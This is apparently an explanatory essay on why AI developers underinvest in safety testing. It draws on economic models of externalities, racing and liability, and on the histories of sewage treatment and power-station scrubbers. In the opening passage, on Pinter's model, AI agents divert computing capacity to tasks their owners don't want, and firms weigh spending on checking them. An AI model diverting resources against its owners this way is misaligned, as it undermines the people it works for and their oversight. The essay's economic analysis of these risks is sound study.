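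Two economic models support the idea that companies undercount the damage they do to others. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a company decides how much AI to use and how much to spend defending it against attack. When part of the loss from a breach falls on outsiders, the company uses at least as much AI as would be best for society, and usually more.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents divert some computing capacity to tasks the owners don't want. As the agents divert more, a loss that hits every company becomes more likely. Each investor considers its exposure to that loss but treats the probability as fixed, because one investor barely affects it. Pinter finds that society can gain if all companies move a little spending from AI capacity to checking their agents. Adding more checks doesn't always help, however.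 In the model, better-behaved agents increase the demand for workers, which raises wages and makes useful work less profitable for the agents, partly undoing the improvement.

A safety test can be worth a lot to society even if it lowers the risk of death only slightly. The American government generally values preventing one death at $10 million when it sets safety rules, according to Stanford GSB (2026). At that value, lowering every American's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion in total. In the same article, the economist Charles Jones argues that even a 1 percent risk from AI would justify economically large measures. But nobody knows how much a given test lowers the risk, and a test that finds a danger lowers it only if the developer then acts on the finding.

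Courts can make companies take more account of the damage they cause without any new law on testing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found the owner at fault after weighing the cost of a radio against the value of the lost cargo. A court could ask whether a cheap test would have prevented an expensive AI accident. Liability would work poorly for the worst accidents, because the damage could exceed what a company and its insurers can pay.

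### Why a test benefits its buyer less than water does

A household that pays for desalinated water gets most of the value because it drinks the water, although others can benefit too. San Diego's plant, for example, would let Arizona take more river water. By contrast, a developer that pays to test its model for weapons risks gets information. If it acts on that information, most of the people protected are strangers who will never know about the test or pay for it.

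Other developers can also copy a good test without sharing its cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably lead companies to do too little exploratory safety research. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) similarly argues that private benchmark makers stop improving their tests too early because they receive only part of the value a good test creates.

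A test maker that receives only part of a test's value can underspend by a larger proportion than the share of value it misses. Suppose the value of a test grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so four times the money gives twice the value. A test maker that receives a fraction a of the value then maximises its profit by spending a² times the socially best amount. If it receives a quarter of the value, it spends a sixteenth of the socially best amount.

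One reply is that testing also finds faults that paying customers care about. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Competition therefore makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

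The provider has a weaker incentive in Tsoy's model because its safety work helps every agency but it collects only part of the gain through its fees. It may therefore spend too little. The model also covers only smaller errors, not catastrophes. It supports the view that the market will pay for tests of whether a chatbot misleads customers, but has little bearing on tests of whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon.

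Concern for their reputation may lead companies to run a wider range of tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a risky release could destroy users' trust, which gives a company a long-term reason to be careful. It also says that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market are lacking, so nobody has measured how strong this motive is.

A catastrophe could also ruin the developers themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

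Self-interest can lead AI companies to slow down. Suppose two companies' profits grow by 8 percent a year if both develop at full speed, and by 4 percent if both slow to the pace of safety research. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, slowing down together is more profitable once that risk exceeds 4 percent, the growth they give up. But each company may still fear that the other will race. Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and restraint can persist at medium levels of risk, and that racing stops being stable only when the risk is high.

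Restraint is also harder when companies can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Findings from outside evaluators could reassure each company that the other isn't secretly racing, a role that has no equivalent in desalination.

Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect developers to test for problems that affect their customers, and perhaps for dangers that would clearly destroy the company, but not for accidents that would do great harm to others and leave the developer in business.

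### Why testing may not get cheaper as desalination did

The energy used for desalination fell towards a fixed minimum, but token budgets for AI tests have to grow as models attempt longer tasks.

The cost of writing the tests may grow as well. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question is most informative when it is about as hard as the AI system being tested can manage, because nearly all systems answer easier questions correctly and fail much harder ones. Old questions therefore become less useful each time AI improves, and replacing them takes experts who can still write problems that are difficult for the best systems.

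Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such questions rises faster and faster as they get harder. Their evidence is pay data for over a thousand professionals from one company, micro1, so the assumption is plausible but not well tested. It also applies less to tasks that a computer can generate and check.

AI testing also has more room for savings than desalination, because no physical law sets a minimum number of tokens for finding out whether a model can break into a network. Anthropic's filters became far cheaper within about a year, which shows that some safety measures can improve faster than reverse osmosis ever did.

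*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* suggests saving money by reserving expensive, very safe systems for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. If a safe system cost 20 times as much as an ordinary one and handled 1 percent of tasks, total cost would rise by 19 percent. If it handled a tenth of a percent, total cost would rise by about 2 percent. The saving depends on recognising dangerous tasks reliably. It is also easier to achieve with models in use than with tests before release, because those tests have to look for dangers nobody has found yet.

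Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily lead to more safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who race one another and divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. Under some conditions in the model, a higher price makes them cut performance more than safety, so their systems are safer. A lower price would then make the systems less safe. Desalination differs because cheaper electricity doesn't make the water more dangerous.

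Compute may not be the main obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* calls safety testing highly affordable compared with training, and published test costs support this for large developers.

### Why delay costs a developer more than a water utility

Water utilities rarely compete for customers. If San Diego takes three more years to build a plant, its residents don't switch to the Los Angeles water supply. An AI developer, however, may lose customers to a rival if it spends three more weeks on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this loss of market share among the pressures that favour speed over safety.

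In the earlier example, delay affects the result much more than the price of compute does. A three-week delay might cost the company $58 million in revenue. If half of that is profit, the full cost of testing rises from $10 million to $39 million, while the benefit to the company is only $6 million. Even if compute were free, the $29 million in lost profit would far exceed that benefit.

Society loses less from the delay than the company does, because some of the company's lost profit goes to rivals. If rivals gain $20 million of the $29 million, the cost to society is $19 million, still below the benefit of $24 million. This estimate leaves out what customers lose by waiting for a better model. If the model were very useful, that loss could raise the cost above the benefit.

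Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition could speed up AI development. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months if they all followed one rule chosen to maximise their combined interests.

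In Gan's model, companies hurry mainly because they want to arrive first, and each bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, instead of the usual 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. Having every company move at the same slower pace lowers it to 4 percent. If something like this were true, spending more compute on safety would reduce the risk far less than allowing more time.

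These numbers illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed. The direction of the effect has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race and found that those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option.

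A common rule makes delay less of a disadvantage, because no company falls behind its rivals if all of them wait. In Gan's model, one company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Voluntary agreements may not solve this problem. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

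### How sewage treatment became a legal duty

Sewage treatment is a closer precedent than desalination, because the town that pays for it mainly protects the people downstream. In the nineteenth century, piped water raised daily water use per person in American cities from about 20 litres to 400. Flush toilets overwhelmed the cesspools, so cities built sewers. By 1890, about 70 percent of the urban population had sewers, according to the National Academies.

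Most of these sewers carried waste straight into rivers, because cities considered the available treatment too expensive. In 1890 and 1891 over 200 people died of typhoid in Lowell and Lawrence, Massachusetts, after towns upstream discharged sewage into the river. Experts disagreed about who should pay. The public health scientist William Sedgwick wanted cities to treat their sewage, while the engineer Allen Hazen wanted the towns downstream to clean their own drinking water.

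Hazen's side won at first. Downstream towns built water treatment plants or moved their intakes, and in 1900 American cities treated less than 5 percent of their sewage. The people at risk paid for their own protection, much as hospitals and banks might have to secure their computers against attacks by AI models that developers have barely tested.

The change took most of the century. Cheaper biological treatment arrived, and people grew more concerned about rivals' and neighbours' waste in their rivers. By 1940, treatment plants served 55 percent of the urban population. Federal grants came after the Second World War, and by 1968 the figure was 96.5 percent, though many plants removed only the solids.

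Most cities already had some sewage treatment before the Clean Water Act of 1972. The Act made biological treatment a general legal requirement and provided $24.6 billion in federal grants, which paid for much of the work. By 2004 only 40 of more than 16,000 public plants reported a lower standard of treatment. Lower cost, public concern, grants and law all contributed, and the history doesn't show which mattered most.

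### How scrubbers got cheaper after governments required them

Scrubbers are a clearer case of the law requiring a technology before it became cheap. A scrubber uses wet limestone to absorb sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain, from a power station's exhaust gas. It makes the electricity more expensive without making it more useful to the customer. Like a test for catastrophic danger, a scrubber mainly protects people who don't pay for it.

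A London power station had a scrubber as early as 1926, and the American government funded research on the technology from the 1950s. But *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that only three commercial units were running at American power stations in 1971. Inventors filed at most four relevant American patents a year before Congress required national air quality standards in 1970, and at least 76 a year afterward.

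Invention followed the laws much more closely than it followed research money. In the longer of two sets of patents, the timing of laws accounted for 39 percent of the variation and public research spending for 4 percent. This is a correlation, but the experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed also thought that national standards had driven invention. Without a requirement, research had given companies little reason to develop technology that power station operators didn't want to buy.

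The 1971 standard let new power stations burn coal with less sulphur instead of installing a scrubber, but a stricter standard in 1979 effectively required a scrubber on every new coal plant. In 1976, a scrubber cost $254 per kilowatt of generating capacity in 1997 prices, or $127 million for a typical 500-megawatt plant. In *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004) found that this cost fell by 11 percent each time world scrubber capacity doubled. At that rate, six doublings would halve the cost. The cost actually halved over about 20 years, and most of the improvement came before 1990.

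Projected running costs also fell, by 40 percent over 13 years, according to Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004) in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*. They also compare when countries adopted a related technology, which removes nitrogen oxides. Japanese power stations installed it in the 1970s and German ones in the 1980s, when their countries required strict controls. American coal plants first used it in 1993. The technology was available to all three countries, so the difference in timing points to their laws.

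Scrubber costs eventually stopped falling and began to rise. Power Magazine's *What's That Scrubber Going to Cost?* reported an average of $319 per kilowatt in its 2007 survey, 21 percent more than in the previous one, as the prices of materials rose. That average isn't directly comparable with the 1976 figure, because it covers different plants and later prices. But the increase resembles what happened to the price of water at Dubai's Hassyan plant.

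The law's details also affected how many scrubbers companies bought. The 1979 standard covered only new or heavily modified plants, so companies had a reason to keep running old ones. From 1990 a more flexible system let them trade pollution permits, and many switched to cleaner coal instead of installing scrubbers. A law that covers only new AI models could similarly encourage developers to keep updating old ones, and a flexible law could lead them to choose the least demanding test.

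Scrubbers differ from AI tests in two ways that make them easier to require. Engineers tracked the cost of one fixed task over time, removing 90 percent of the sulphur from a standard plant's exhaust, whereas AI tests have to become more demanding as models improve. Inspectors can also measure the sulphur leaving a chimney, but no instrument measures how much danger remains in an AI model. A government can therefore require a developer to run a test more easily than it can require the model to be safe.
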